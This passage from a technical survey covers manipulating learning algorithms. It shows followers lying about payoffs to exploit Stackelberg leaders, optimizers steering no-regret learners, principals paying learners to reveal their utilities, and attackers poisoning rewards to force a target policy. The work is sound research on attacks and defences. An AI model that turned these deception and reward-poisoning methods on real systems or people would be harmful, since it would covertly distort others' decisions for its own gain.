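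The poacher can achieve this by reporting that the north is worth 0.5 every day, and that the south is worth 1 when the ranger is in the north and 0 when the ranger is in the south. The south is then worth p on average. A poacher with these payoffs would hunt north when p is below 0.5 and south when p is above 0.5, and would be indifferent at 0.5. The ranger gets p when the poacher hunts north and 1 − p when the poacher hunts south, so the ranger can get at most 0.5 and chooses p = 0.5 to get it. The poacher then hunts north and earns 2, twice the honest payoff, while the ranger's payoff is halved.

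Under the false payoffs, the poacher is indifferent at p = 0.5, so the result depends on how ties are broken. The usual solution for these games, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, because the leader could make the follower strictly prefer that action with a tiny change to its strategy. This rule doesn't break the tie here, because the ranger gets 0.5 either way. There are therefore two equilibria, and the poacher needs the one in which it hunts in the north.

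The poacher can avoid relying on luck by valuing the north at 0.51 in its false report. Its reported best response then switches to the south at p = 0.51. At that point the ranger gets 0.51 if the poacher hunts north and 0.49 if it hunts south, so the tie-break now favours the north and the poacher earns 1.98. Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can always get a unique outcome for an arbitrarily small loss if the leader has a single best action against each response. Without that condition, the follower may have to give up its whole payoff to get a unique outcome. In one of their games, the follower gets 1 if the leader happens to choose the right equilibrium, but 0 in every outcome that a report can make unique.

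### When the poacher misjudges the ranger

The poacher lies about one number, the patrol share at which it switches to the south. The number it should claim depends on the ranger's payoffs.

Suppose the poacher wrongly believes that catching someone in the south, the bottom-right cell, is worth 2 to the ranger. The poacher then thinks the ranger gets p when the poacher hunts north and 2(1 − p) when the poacher hunts south. These are equal at p = 2/3, so the poacher claims to switch from north to south at that point. The real ranger can get 2/3 by patrolling the north on two thirds of days, while the poacher still hunts there, or at most 1/3 by patrolling it more, which makes the poacher hunt south. The ranger chooses the first option, and the poacher earns 3 − 4/3, or about 1.67, which is less than the best lie would bring but still well above 1.

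Suppose instead that the poacher is wrong about the top-left cell and believes that a catch in the north is worth 2 to the ranger. The ranger's supposed payoffs are then 2p and 1 − p, which are equal at p = 1/3. The poacher claims to switch there and expects to earn 3 − 2/3, or about 2.33. But at p = 1/3 the real ranger gets only 1/3 if the poacher hunts north and 2/3 if the poacher hunts south. Under the reported payoffs the poacher is indifferent, so the tie is broken in the ranger's favour and the poacher has to hunt south and earns nothing. Refusing to break the tie that way would not help, because the ranger would raise p slightly above 1/3, and a poacher with the reported payoffs would then strictly prefer the south. The real poacher could still go north, but that would contradict the reported payoffs.

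| Poacher's belief | Claimed switching point | Poacher expects | Poacher gets | Ranger gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| A catch in the south is worth 2 | 2/3 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| A catch in the north is worth 2 | 1/3 | 2.33 | 0 | 0.67 |

The poacher loses only a little by claiming a switching point that is too high, but loses everything if it is too low. Like the radon developer, an unsure poacher can therefore claim a higher point to be safe. Claiming to switch at 0.9 earns only 1.2, but it works against any ranger who values a catch in the south at up to nine times a catch in the north. A poacher with only a very rough idea of the ranger's priorities can therefore still do better by lying than by being honest.

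The ranger's choice affects where the poacher goes, a complication that the radon case did not have. Knowing the utility gaps was enough in the umbrella case because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Suppose the ranger gets an extra 1 whenever the poacher hunts south, perhaps because the rare animals live in the north. This leaves the gap between the ranger's two options unchanged in each column. But the ranger can now guarantee 1 by always patrolling the north, so the maximin value rises from 0.5 to 1, and no lie earns the poacher more than honesty does. A poacher who didn't know about the bonus and claimed to switch at 0.5 would end up in the south with nothing. So to manipulate a leader, the follower must also know how much the leader cares about the follower's response itself.

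### Learning by false reports

Chen and colleagues start with a follower who knows its own payoffs and nothing about the leader's. The follower can report any payoffs, and the leader commits to its best strategy against each report. They model the leader's responses as an equilibrium oracle. The follower submits a false payoff matrix and an outcome (x, j), and the oracle returns whether that outcome is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium of the game with the leader's true payoffs and the reported ones.

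The poacher can use the oracle to compare the ranger's payoffs, though it never reveals them directly. Suppose the poacher submits payoffs that make hunting in the north better every day, and asks whether "ranger always north, poacher north" is an equilibrium. The answer is yes if patrolling the north is the ranger's best response to hunting there, and no if some other patrol is better.

The poacher can then change the report so that the south is exactly as good as the north if the ranger is always in the south, and worse otherwise. The ranger now has two candidates, the best outcome with hunting in the north and the single outcome in which both are always in the south. The oracle answers yes to both if they are worth the same to the ranger, and otherwise only to the one worth more. In this game both are worth 1, so the oracle answers yes to both, which would rule out the two mistaken beliefs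 in the table.

The poacher has to search for the switching point. If the poacher claims to switch at 1/3, hunting in the south is the only response that is part of an equilibrium, so 1/3 is too low. At 2/3, hunting in the north is the only such response, so 2/3 is higher than necessary. At 1/2, the oracle confirms that both responses are part of an equilibrium, which makes 1/2 the best lie in a game with two responses. The reports of 1/3 and 2/3, which were mistakes for a poacher who acted on them, help a poacher who is still learning to narrow the search.

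Larger games need more steps. For each of its responses, the follower first learns which changes in the leader's mix raise the leader's payoff. It adjusts its reported payoffs until several mixes along the edge of a region are all equilibria, which shows that the leader values them equally. It then puts the responses on a common scale by finding pairs of outcomes, under different responses, that the leader values equally. Two such pairs fix the relative scale and offset of two responses, just as two matching readings are enough to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius. The offset includes, for example, the ranger's bonus for keeping the poacher out of the north. The follower can then compute its best lie using the resulting substitute for the leader's payoff matrix.

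The follower still doesn't learn the leader's payoffs completely, because it can't determine their common scale or the constant added to all of them, as in the umbrella example. It also can't work out the leader's payoffs for responses that are always very good for the leader, but it doesn't need to, because those responses don't affect the maximin value.

Chen and colleagues prove that the number of queries and the computing time are both polynomial in the number of bits needed to write down the leader's payoffs. The answer is exact because the payoffs are rational numbers, which a search can determine exactly. A leader trying to learn how a follower responds can need exponentially many queries in the worst case, so secrecy about payoffs protects the leader less than it protects the follower. But a polynomial bound only limits how fast the number of queries grows, and the number could still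 be large for a realistic game. The bound also doesn't account for what the follower loses while it learns, since each report in the search is a real interaction and some, like the claimed switch at 1/3, give the follower a payoff of zero.

### How much the leader must overlook

The result depends on the leader treating every report as true and optimising against it. A leader that expected lies could commit in advance to a response to each possible report, but Gan and colleagues show that finding the best such policy is computationally intractable in general.

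The attack also works only if the leader doesn't notice that the reports come from the same follower. Chen and colleagues have in mind online platforms, where a user can easily open many accounts and the platform tailors its offer to each one. A leader that linked the accounts would see the reported payoffs keep changing, which wouldn't happen with an honest follower whose payoffs are fixed. Once the follower settles on a final lie, it behaves consistently, so the lie is much harder to detect than the search for it.

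A follower who can't change identity must mislead the leader within one long relationship, where patience matters. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies a follower who knows the leader's payoffs and algorithm but values each round's payoff at γ times the previous one's. If the leader waits D rounds before using what it observes, the follower will give up at most γ^D/(1 − γ) of its payoff in any round to mislead it. With payoffs between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, that is about 0.05. Chen and colleagues describe their case as roughly the opposite, with a patient follower and a less patient leader. The result from Chen and colleagues is therefore most worrying for a platform that adjusts quickly to new users.

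Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, keep the single follower but cap the expected sum of its squared departures from honest responses over T rounds at C. They prove that, against a worst-case follower, the leader's regret grows at the rate max{log T, min{C, T}}, and that no way of estimating the follower's payoffs from its past actions does better. With no manipulation, the regret grows only logarithmically. If C grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and the leader's average regret per round does not shrink to zero. Part of the proof shows that if a leader can tell two similar followers apart, one of them has a reason to copy the other. The follower in this result already knows the leader's learning rule and objective, so the paper shows how much manipulation can harm the leader without establishing what a follower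 must learn before it can manipulate.

Manipulation doesn't always hurt the leader. Güçlü and colleagues give an example in which the leader's estimates are biased and a small amount of manipulation happens to make them more accurate. Gan and colleagues use a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the leader must commit to either cooperating or defecting. An honest follower would always defect, so the leader defects and both get −2. If the follower pretends to prefer mutual cooperation, the leader cooperates and both get −1.

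The assumption about ties may be the hardest to meet in practice. Chen and colleagues let the follower ask about a specific equilibrium when there are several, and they say their results don't carry over to a leader that picks one itself. The follower might then be unable to check that two outcomes are worth the same to the leader, and the method relies on such checks. If the poacher claims to switch at 1/3, the ranger sends the poacher south by patrolling the north on slightly more than a third of days. A ranger who preferred the poacher to hunt in the north would patrol it on slightly less than a third. A poacher who saw only the daily patrols would need a very long record to tell the two rangers apart. Whether a follower can learn a nearly optimal lie from weaker information is an open question. In the two-by-two game, the follower could at least stop the search early and claim a switching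 point safely above the value it was searching for.

### A follower who sees only its own rewards

In *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024), the leader uses a no-regret algorithm, rather than a report from the follower, to find out which action gives it the highest reward. Each round, the leader plays one definite action, the follower sees it and responds, and the leader sees its own reward. The paper's example again lists the leader's average payoff first.

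| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Action 2 | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

An honest follower always chooses response 1. The leader learns that action 1 gives it 0.3 and action 2 gives it 0.2, so it settles on action 1 and the follower gets 0.1. A manipulative follower answers action 1 with response 2. The follower loses 0.05 each time it does this, but the leader now gets only 0.1 from action 1 and moves to action 2. The follower answers action 2 with response 1 and gets 1. It loses little in total from the manipulation because the leader tries action 1 less and less often.

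A follower who knows both players' payoffs, whom Yu and Chen call omniscient, has a simple way to find the best manipulation. It picks the action-response pair that gives it the highest payoff and plans to answer every other action with the response worst for the leader. If the leader would then prefer the action in that pair, the plan works. If not, the follower discards the pair and tries the next best. This test is essentially the maximin condition again, for a leader that doesn't randomise.

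They also study a follower who has to learn the payoffs but sees a noisy version of the leader's reward after each round. This follower chooses a target using high estimates of its own rewards and chooses punishments using low estimates of the leader's. Against one of the two leader algorithms they consider, the number of rounds in which it fails to use the best manipulation grows only logarithmically with the length of the game. In a randomly generated game with five actions and five responses, the omniscient follower earned about 0.22 more per round than an honest one, and the follower with noisy information about 0.3 more, on a scale from 0 to 1. These results come from one game, so they don't establish how large the advantage usually is.

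Yu and Chen conclude that a follower who sees only its own rewards can't manipulate the leader and should respond honestly. They don't prove this, and it seems too strong, because the leader's behaviour also reveals what the leader wants. Their example has only four ways to assign a response to each action. A follower could try each one for long enough that a gradually adapting leader settles again, then keep whichever brought it the highest average reward. It would find the manipulation worth 1 without ever seeing a leader payoff.

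This brute-force approach soon becomes impractical. With five actions and five responses, the follower has 5⁵ = 3,125 assignments to try, but only 25 pairs of payoffs to estimate if it sees the leader's rewards. In this setting, information about the leader's rewards mainly saves the follower time.

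## Steering a no-regret learner whose payoffs are unknown

In Yu and Chen's game, the leader learned from its own rewards, and the follower steered it by choosing how to respond to each action. An attacker can try to steer other no-regret learners without altering any records, either through its own moves in a repeated game or by paying the learner for some of its actions. The learner's rewards are genuine, so a check for falsified rewards would find nothing.

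Researchers usually call this attacker the optimizer. In each round, the optimizer and the learner choose their actions at the same time. The learner then sees how well its actions did and adjusts its future choices.

### What an optimizer can get when it knows the payoffs

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) assumes that the optimizer knows the learner's payoffs. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimizer could get by committing to one fixed mix of actions and letting the learner respond optimally. The paper proves that, against any no-regret learner, the optimizer can get an average payoff as close as it likes to this value. The best mix often leaves the learner indifferent between two actions, so the optimizer shifts it slightly to make the response it wants strictly better. It then plays the shifted mix every round, and the learner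 settles on that response.

The guarantee covers a single learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learners in which the optimizer gets strictly less than its Stackelberg value.

The optimizer can do much better than the Stackelberg value against some algorithms. A mean-based learner nearly always plays whichever action would have earned the most so far. Several popular algorithms work this way, including multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of actions with high past payoffs. In Deng and colleagues' example, with a number substituted for a small constant, the optimizer's payoff comes first.

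| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but no fixed mix achieves this. If the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle and the optimizer gets −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it gets at most 0 on average whatever the learner does. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

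Suppose instead that the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The next table gives the total each of the learner's actions would have earned by then.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 500 rounds of Top | 10 | −500 | 0 |
| After 10 rounds of Bottom | 0 | −490 | 0 |
| After 500 rounds of Bottom | −490 | 0 | 0 |

After the switch, the learner plays Left for ten rounds, until Left's small lead disappears. It then plays Right for about 490 rounds, because Middle's bad results in the first half still lower its total payoff. The optimizer earns 2 in each of those 490 or so rounds, which averages to about 0.98 per round over the whole game.

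### Swap regret as protection

The learner in this example has no regret in the ordinary sense. It earned about 0 in total, and no single action played throughout would have earned more. But in the 490 rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned 1 each time. Swap regret counts this loss by comparing the learner's total with what it would have earned had it consistently replaced each action with another, such as Right with Middle. A no-swap-regret learner's average swap regret approaches zero.

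Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains why such a learner would escape the trap. The learner keeps a separate record of payoffs for the rounds in which it played each action. When it switches to Right, it starts a new record, in which Middle looks better almost at once. The 500 bad rounds for Middle are in the record for Left, so they don't stop the learner from switching to Middle.

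Deng and colleagues prove that no optimizer can average more than its Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner in the long run. This follows from grouping the rounds by the learner's action. The optimizer's moves within each group average out to a mixed strategy. If another action did much better against that strategy, the learner would have high swap regret, so the action it played must be close to a best response. The optimizer therefore gets about as much in that group as it could have got by openly committing to the mixed strategy, which is at most the Stackelberg value.

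The learner has some protection even if it doesn't detect an attack or know that it has an opponent. The protection is limited because the optimizer can still steer the learner to the Stackelberg outcome, which may be poor for the learner.

With only two actions, any no-regret learner already has this protection because it also has low swap regret. The learner could replace the first action with the second, the second with the first, or both, and the regret for doing both is the sum of the other two. With more actions, ordinary no-regret isn't enough. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any algorithm without low swap regret, some game lets an optimizer beat its Stackelberg value by a lasting margin. That game can be very large, with 2^N optimizer actions when the learner has N.

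The protection can take a long time to work. In one of Hartline's examples, the optimizer earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner slightly prefers Right to Left when the optimizer plays Up, and is indifferent otherwise. The optimizer's Stackelberg value is 0, but if the learner's preference for Right is worth only 0.01, a learner whose average swap regret is still 0.005 may be giving the optimizer 0.5 per round. Hartline also notes that games with private information and games played over several turns require stronger conditions than low swap regret. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) proves that the guarantee doesn't extend to groups, because an optimizer can jointly manipulate two learners even if neither has any swap regret. In its example, both learners want to match the optimizer's action, and the optimizer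 wants them to choose different actions.

### Two payoff matrices that defeat any optimizer

The optimizer needed to know the learner's payoffs to plan both the fixed mix and the switch from Top to Bottom. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that an optimizer that knows only its own payoffs can't, in general, learn enough from play to get its Stackelberg value if all it knows about the learner is that the learner has no regret. The proof needs only two candidate payoff matrices for the learner, and it holds even if the optimizer knows that one of them is correct.

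The table below uses their matrices with the constant set to 0.1. One possible learner always prefers Right. The other prefers Left when the optimizer plays Top and Right when the optimizer plays Bottom.

| Optimizer and learner play | Optimizer gets | Right-only learner gets | Matching learner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top, Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom, Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
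| Bottom, Right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Against the Right-only learner, the optimizer does best by always playing Bottom, which earns it 0.1 per round. Against the matching learner, the optimizer should play Top just over half the time, because the learner then prefers Left and the optimizer earns almost 0.5 per round.

To get 0.1 from the Right-only learner, the optimizer must play Bottom in nearly every round. The matching learner can then also play Right forever without regret, because Right is its best response to Bottom. The optimizer sees the same behaviour from both learners, so it keeps playing Bottom and gets 0.1 from the matching learner instead of the 0.5 it could have had.

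The optimizer could test the learner by playing Top for a while, but a no-regret guarantee only requires average regret to vanish over a long game, so the matching learner can ignore any test that takes up a small enough share of the rounds. A test that lasts for a fixed share of the game would force a response, but the optimizer would lose 0.1 in every round of Top if the learner were Right-only. In the proof, the matching learner plays Right until the optimizer has strayed from Bottom by more than a set amount, then switches to a standard no-regret algorithm, so it has no regret whatever the optimizer does.

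The matching learner benefits from this slowness because it gets 1 per round while the optimizer plays Bottom, compared with about 0.5 if the optimizer had worked out the learner's payoffs. Like the poacher who misreported its payoffs, the learner gains by acting as if its payoffs were different.

The theorem is a worst-case result about an unusual learner. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar fix the optimizer's plan first, then design a learner to defeat it, using the optimizer's payoffs to decide when the learner should switch. This learner's regret can grow much faster than the square root of the number of rounds, the typical rate for standard algorithms.

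These two matrices defeat the optimizer only if it doesn't know how quickly the learner must respond. Suppose it knows that the learner's total regret will never exceed 1,000 in a game of a million rounds. To test which learner it faces, it can play Top for the first 30,000 rounds. Each Right adds 1 to the matching learner's regret, so that learner has to play Left in at least 29,000 of them. (The learner can't exceed the limit and count on reducing its regret later, because the optimizer could mix Top and Bottom equally from then on, which would hold that regret constant.) Against a Right-only learner, the test lowers the optimizer's total payoff by at most 3,000, or 0.003 per round over the whole game.

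Knowing the correct matrix would also be enough, since both learners can be steered. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar cite an earlier result that an optimizer can learn to steer a learner whose regret is low over every stretch of the game. Such a learner has to respond to a long run of Top.

### Which features of the payoffs matter

The optimizer needs to know which of its own mixed strategies make each of the learner's actions a best response, but not the learner's exact payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar call each such set of strategies a facet. For the matching learner, Left is a best response when the optimizer plays Top at least half the time, and Right is a best response when it plays Top at most half the time.

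As in the umbrella example, only the differences in utility between the learner's own actions matter, because a no-regret learner treats the optimizer's moves as given. By contrast, the poacher also had to know how much the ranger cared about where the poacher hunted.

The optimizer can estimate the regions with some error, as long as it leaves a margin for that error. If it plays Top 48% of the time against the matching learner, the learner chooses Right and the optimizer gets about 0.05. At 52%, the learner chooses Left and the optimizer gets 0.48. The best mix is on the boundary, so an optimizer that isn't sure where the boundary is should choose a mix that produces the response it wants under every payoff matrix consistent with its estimate. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar call this pessimism. The radon developer's extra deletions similarly guarded against a wrong estimate of the regulator's utilities.

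A safety margin also makes the learner settle sooner. When the optimizer plays Top 52% of the time, the matching learner loses 0.04 per round by playing Right. If the learner's regret stays below 1,000, it can play Right in at most 25,000 of a million rounds. The optimizer loses about 11,000 in those rounds and another 20,000 because it isn't exactly on the boundary, for a total of about 0.03 per round. A smaller margin would reduce the second loss but let the learner play Right more often.

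If the learner's regret over T rounds is of order f(T), balancing the two losses gives a total loss of order √(T × f(T)). Even an optimizer that knows the payoffs can't achieve an essentially better rate. For a learner whose regret grows like √T, the total loss grows like T^(3/4), so the loss per round shrinks like T^(−1/4).

### Learners whose updates reveal their payoffs

These results lead to an explore-then-commit strategy. The optimizer spends a small share of the game estimating the learner's payoffs, then plays a pessimistic mixed strategy until the end. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar show how to estimate these payoffs for two classes of learning algorithm, in both cases with an optimizer that sees the probability the learner assigns to each action in every round. An optimizer that saw only the action the learner drew would probably need far more rounds.

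An ascent algorithm always changes its probabilities in a direction that would have improved its payoff against the optimizer's last move. If the learner has two actions, the direction shows which one was the better response. The boundary lies below the share of Top that the optimizer just played if the matching learner moves towards Left, and above it if the learner moves towards Right. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. The optimizer needs to know only that the learner uses some ascent algorithm. An optimizer with more than two actions can run a search for each pair of them, but it is an open question whether a similar method works when the learner has more than two actions.

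For a learner with any number of actions, the optimizer can use more detailed knowledge of the algorithm. One example is stochastic mirror ascent, a family of algorithms in which the learner's new action probabilities depend on its old ones, the latest payoffs, a step size and some noise. If the optimizer knows the update rule and the step size, it can infer the payoffs from the change in probabilities. It plays each of its own actions many times to average out the noise.

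Multiplicative weights, for example, multiplies the odds of one action against another by exp(η × gap) after each round, where η is the step size and the gap is the difference between their latest payoffs. Suppose η is 0.1, there is no noise, and the optimizer plays Top once. The matching learner's odds of playing Left rise by about 10.5%, while the Right-only learner's odds fall by about 1%. One round is therefore enough to distinguish the two matrices that the optimizer failed on when it didn't know the algorithm.

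A learner could add noise to its updates to hide its payoffs, but this only delays the optimizer. In Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar's bound, the optimizer can choose the length of the exploration phase so that it loses on the order of T^(2/3) by exploring. For a learner with √T regret, that is less than the T^(3/4) the optimizer loses anyway.

### Paying the learner to reveal its utilities

An optimizer that can only make moves in the game can't learn everything about a learner's utilities. The Right-only learner prefers Right whatever the optimizer does, so its choices reveal little about how strong that preference is. An optimizer that could also pay the learner could measure the preference by finding the smallest payment that gets it to play Left.

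*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a principal who watches the learners play and can add a non-negative payment to the reward for any action. At the start, the principal knows only the range in which the learners' utilities lie. The paper presents the method as a way to steer learners towards "desirable outcomes", but it works just as well if only the principal finds them desirable.

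Raising the payment for an action until a no-regret learner switches to it may reveal very little about the learner's payoffs, because its choices also depend on earlier payments. If its past choices have done much better than any single action would have, it can play badly for many rounds before it has any regret.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead have the principal play a zero-sum game against the learner. The learner tries to maximise its utility plus payments, and the principal tries to minimise the same total. The payments must be between 0 and 2 for each action and add up to the number of actions. The principal does best by making all the actions equally attractive, because otherwise the learner could pick one with a higher total. The payments then exactly offset the differences in utility.

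Suppose a learner gets a utility of 0.8 from action A and 0.2 from action B. The principal doesn't know this and starts by offering a payment of 1 for each. After every round, it cuts its offer for the action the learner played by 0.05 and raises the other offer by the same amount. If the learner plays A for the first seven rounds, the offers change as follows.

| Round | Payment for A | Payment for B | Total from A | Total from B |
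|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 1.35 | 1.45 | 1.55 |

From round 8, B is worth more than A. Once the learner moves to B, the payment for B starts to fall and the payment for A rises again. With suitably small steps, the average payments over a long run approach 0.7 and 1.3. Reversing their signs gives −0.7 and −1.3. The principal can recover only the difference between these values, 0.6, which is exactly the gap between the learner's utilities.

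The method works because both sides have no regret, and in a zero-sum game the average play of two no-regret players approaches an equilibrium. A slow learner might stay with A long after round 8 and push the payments well past the balance point, but its regret guarantee limits how long it can earn less than it would by playing B. The principal doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner uses.

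For a single learner with m actions and regret of at most C√T, the principal can estimate every utility gap to within order ε in (m³ + C²m²)/ε² rounds, up to a constant factor. No method can avoid the 1/ε² dependence, since at least C²/(4ε²) rounds are necessary, which is 2,500 when C = 1 and ε = 0.01. This is because a learner with some regret to spare can behave as if its utilities were slightly different, and the principal can't tell that these aren't its true utilities.

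A learner can use the same slack to hide its utilities. *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (2025) suggests that a learner might turn down good offers to get better ones, or randomise to conceal what it wants. To keep up this deception against the zero-sum method, the learner would have to give up some reward in every round, so it would no longer have vanishing regret.

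The payments are large. In the example, the learner ends up playing A and B about equally often, so the principal pays about 1 per round, more than the learner's utility from either action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest total payment needed to learn a game grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds it takes.

They attribute the contrast with the impossibility theorem to the payments, but that is only part of the explanation. They also assume that regret stays below C√T, and a similar limit was enough to distinguish the Right-only learner from the matching one.

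### How much ignorance costs the principal

When several learners play against each other, each one's utilities depend on what the others do. The principal pays all but one of them heavily to stick to chosen actions, measures the remaining learner's utilities, and repeats this for every combination of actions. It also sends each learner private signals. The learners must have low regret separately for each signal, so that low regret under one signal can't offset high regret under another. The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of action combinations, which grows exponentially with the number of learners.

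The principal can then steer the learners. Zhang, Chen and colleagues compare its results with the best value it could get, after payments, from recommendations that the learners have no reason to disobey. Over T rounds, even a principal that knows all the utilities can't beat this benchmark by more than an amount of order T^(−1/2) per round. A principal that starts without knowing them can get within an amount of order T^(−1/4) of the benchmark. Both amounts shrink toward zero as T grows, so not knowing the utilities at the start slows the principal down but doesn't reduce what it can get per round in the long run. In a game of 100 million rounds, the two amounts are 0.0001 and 0.01, before multiplying by factors that depend on the size of the game.

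The slower rate comes from a trade-off between estimation time and payments. Estimating the utilities more precisely takes up more of the game, but if the estimates are off by ε, the principal has to pay at least 2ε extra to make sure that nobody disobeys. The two losses balance when ε is about T^(−1/4).

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends this work to games with several turns and hidden information, such as poker. The principal sees only the moves the players make, not the probabilities with which they choose them or what they would have done in situations that didn't arise.

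The principal can still search for the payment at which a learner switches, and it can solve the memory problem by giving each test a new context, such as a new label on the task. This requires the learner to treat every context as a separate learning problem. In the two-action example, a payment of 0.6 makes B as good as A. The principal knows only that this payment lies between 0 and 1, so it tests 0.25 and 0.75 in separate contexts. With C = 1, each test lasts 256 rounds.

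If the learner plays B in at least three quarters of the rounds, the payment was roughly high enough. If it plays B in at most a quarter, the payment was too low or only just sufficient. Anything in between is inconclusive and means the payment was close to the switching point. The two payments tested can't both be close to that point, so at least one test gives a clear answer. Here the payment of 0.25 is clearly too low. After allowing for the learner's regret, the principal can rule out switching points below about 0.17. Each pair of tests removes at least a sixth of the remaining range.

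For a single learner, this cuts the dependence on the number of actions from m³ to m, a hundredfold reduction with ten actions, ignoring constants. But it assumes that the learner starts afresh in each context, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues don't need to assume for a single learner. A learner that recognised the same task under a new label could carry over what it had learned, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

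Yorulmaz and Başar also steer the players while learning about them. Over T rounds, the principal's shortfall from its best equilibrium shrinks at a rate of about T^(−1/4). Its average payment goes to zero at a rate of about T^(−1/8), which is so slow that halving the payment takes about 256 times as many rounds.

### Exploiting the victim's exploration

An attacker can also exploit private information about how a learner explores. Many learners explore by making small random changes to their actions and observing the results. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) shows that an opponent with even partial information about these changes can shift the outcome of learning. The opponent does this without altering the victim's measurements, unlike attackers who tamper with rewards directly.

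In one studied setting, two players each choose a quantity, such as how much demand to place on a shared resource, and try to minimise their own costs. In each round, one player, the victim, moves its choice slightly in a random direction and measures its cost. If the cost is high, it moves away from that direction. Over many rounds, these adjustments follow the slope of its cost function, but only if the other player's random changes are unrelated to the victim's.

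Suppose the deceiver gets a noisy signal of the victim's random change in demand early enough to react in the same round. Whenever the victim raises its demand slightly, the deceiver raises its own too. The extra congestion raises the victim's cost, and the victim attributes the whole increase to its own demand. It therefore cuts back, and the deceiver gets more of the resource.

In mathematical terms, the victim should be following the slope of its cost J₁ with respect to its own action, ∇₁J₁. On average it follows

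∇₁J₁ + cΓᵀ∇₂J₁

where ∇₂J₁ is the effect of the deceiver's action on the victim's cost, c is how strongly the deceiver reacts, and Γ measures how closely the signal tracks the victim's exploration. (Both versions also contain a small error from the size of the random changes.) The extra term doesn't fade with time. Tang and colleagues prove that play settles near a new equilibrium, provided that c isn't too large.

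In the numerical example, two players divide their demand between two resources. The deceiver sees a noisy version of the victim's exploration in 75% of rounds and reacts with c = 0.8, so on average it matches 60% of each exploratory change. At the normal equilibrium, the victim's demand on the second resource is 2, and a small change in that demand does not affect the victim's cost. The deceiver's reactions make that cost appear to rise by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 per extra unit of demand.

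| | Normal equilibrium | With deception |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's demand on the two resources | 0.67, 2.00 | 0.48, 1.44 |
| Deceiver's demand on the two resources | 2.67, 1.00 | 2.76, 1.26 |

The deceiver's long-run cost falls by about 1.15. The cost function that Tang and colleagues give implies that the victim's rises by about 0.8.

The deceiver can produce this shift without knowing the victim's payoffs, but whether it benefits depends on them. The deceiver's reaction has no effect if the victim's cost doesn't respond to the part of the deceiver's behaviour that the signal controls. In other games the deceiver may have to react in the opposite direction, with a negative c. Tang and colleagues give a condition on both players' costs under which some value of c helps the deceiver. A deceiver that can't check this condition might still try a small positive and a small negative c and keep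 whichever lowers its own cost.

The victim can defend itself without knowing its opponent's payoffs or detecting any deception, as long as the leaked signal doesn't reveal how it actually explores. In simulations, play returned close to the normal equilibrium when the victim drew a new random change after the leak, or when it secretly reversed the direction of the change half the time. Delaying the deceiver's information by one round also worked, because by then the victim was exploring in a new random direction.

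## Poisoning rewards without knowing them, in bandits and reinforcement learning

The attackers in repeated games did not falsify the learner's rewards. An attacker who sits between a learner and its environment can instead change each reward before the learner sees it. For example, a dishonest seller can feed fake purchases and reviews to a shop's ranking system. For a reinforcement learner, this amounts to rewriting its utility function, and the attack takes the least effort when the attacker knows that function.

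### The smallest change that makes a policy best

In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) study an attacker who knows the true rewards and the transition probabilities (the chance that each action leads to each state). The attacker looks for the smallest change to the rewards that makes its target policy better than every other policy by a margin ε.

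The paper proves that the attacker only has to make the target policy outperform its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state. With 100 states and two actions per state, there are 100 neighbours, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ policies in total.

If the attacker changes only the rewards for actions outside the target policy, the solution is a formula. Let ρ be the target policy's average reward per step. Let ρ′ be the average reward of the neighbour that takes action a in state s, and μ′ the share of its time that this neighbour spends in s. The attacker lowers the reward for a in s by

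max{0, (ρ′ − ρ + ε)/μ′}

Suppose the target policy earns 0.3 per step, and a neighbour earns 0.4 and spends a quarter of its time in the state where the two differ. With ε at 0.1, the attacker lowers the reward for the neighbour's action there by (0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1)/0.25 = 0.8. The neighbour's average then falls from 0.4 to 0.2, exactly ε below the target's. An agent that expects a minimal attack can use this exact gap to infer something about the original rewards.

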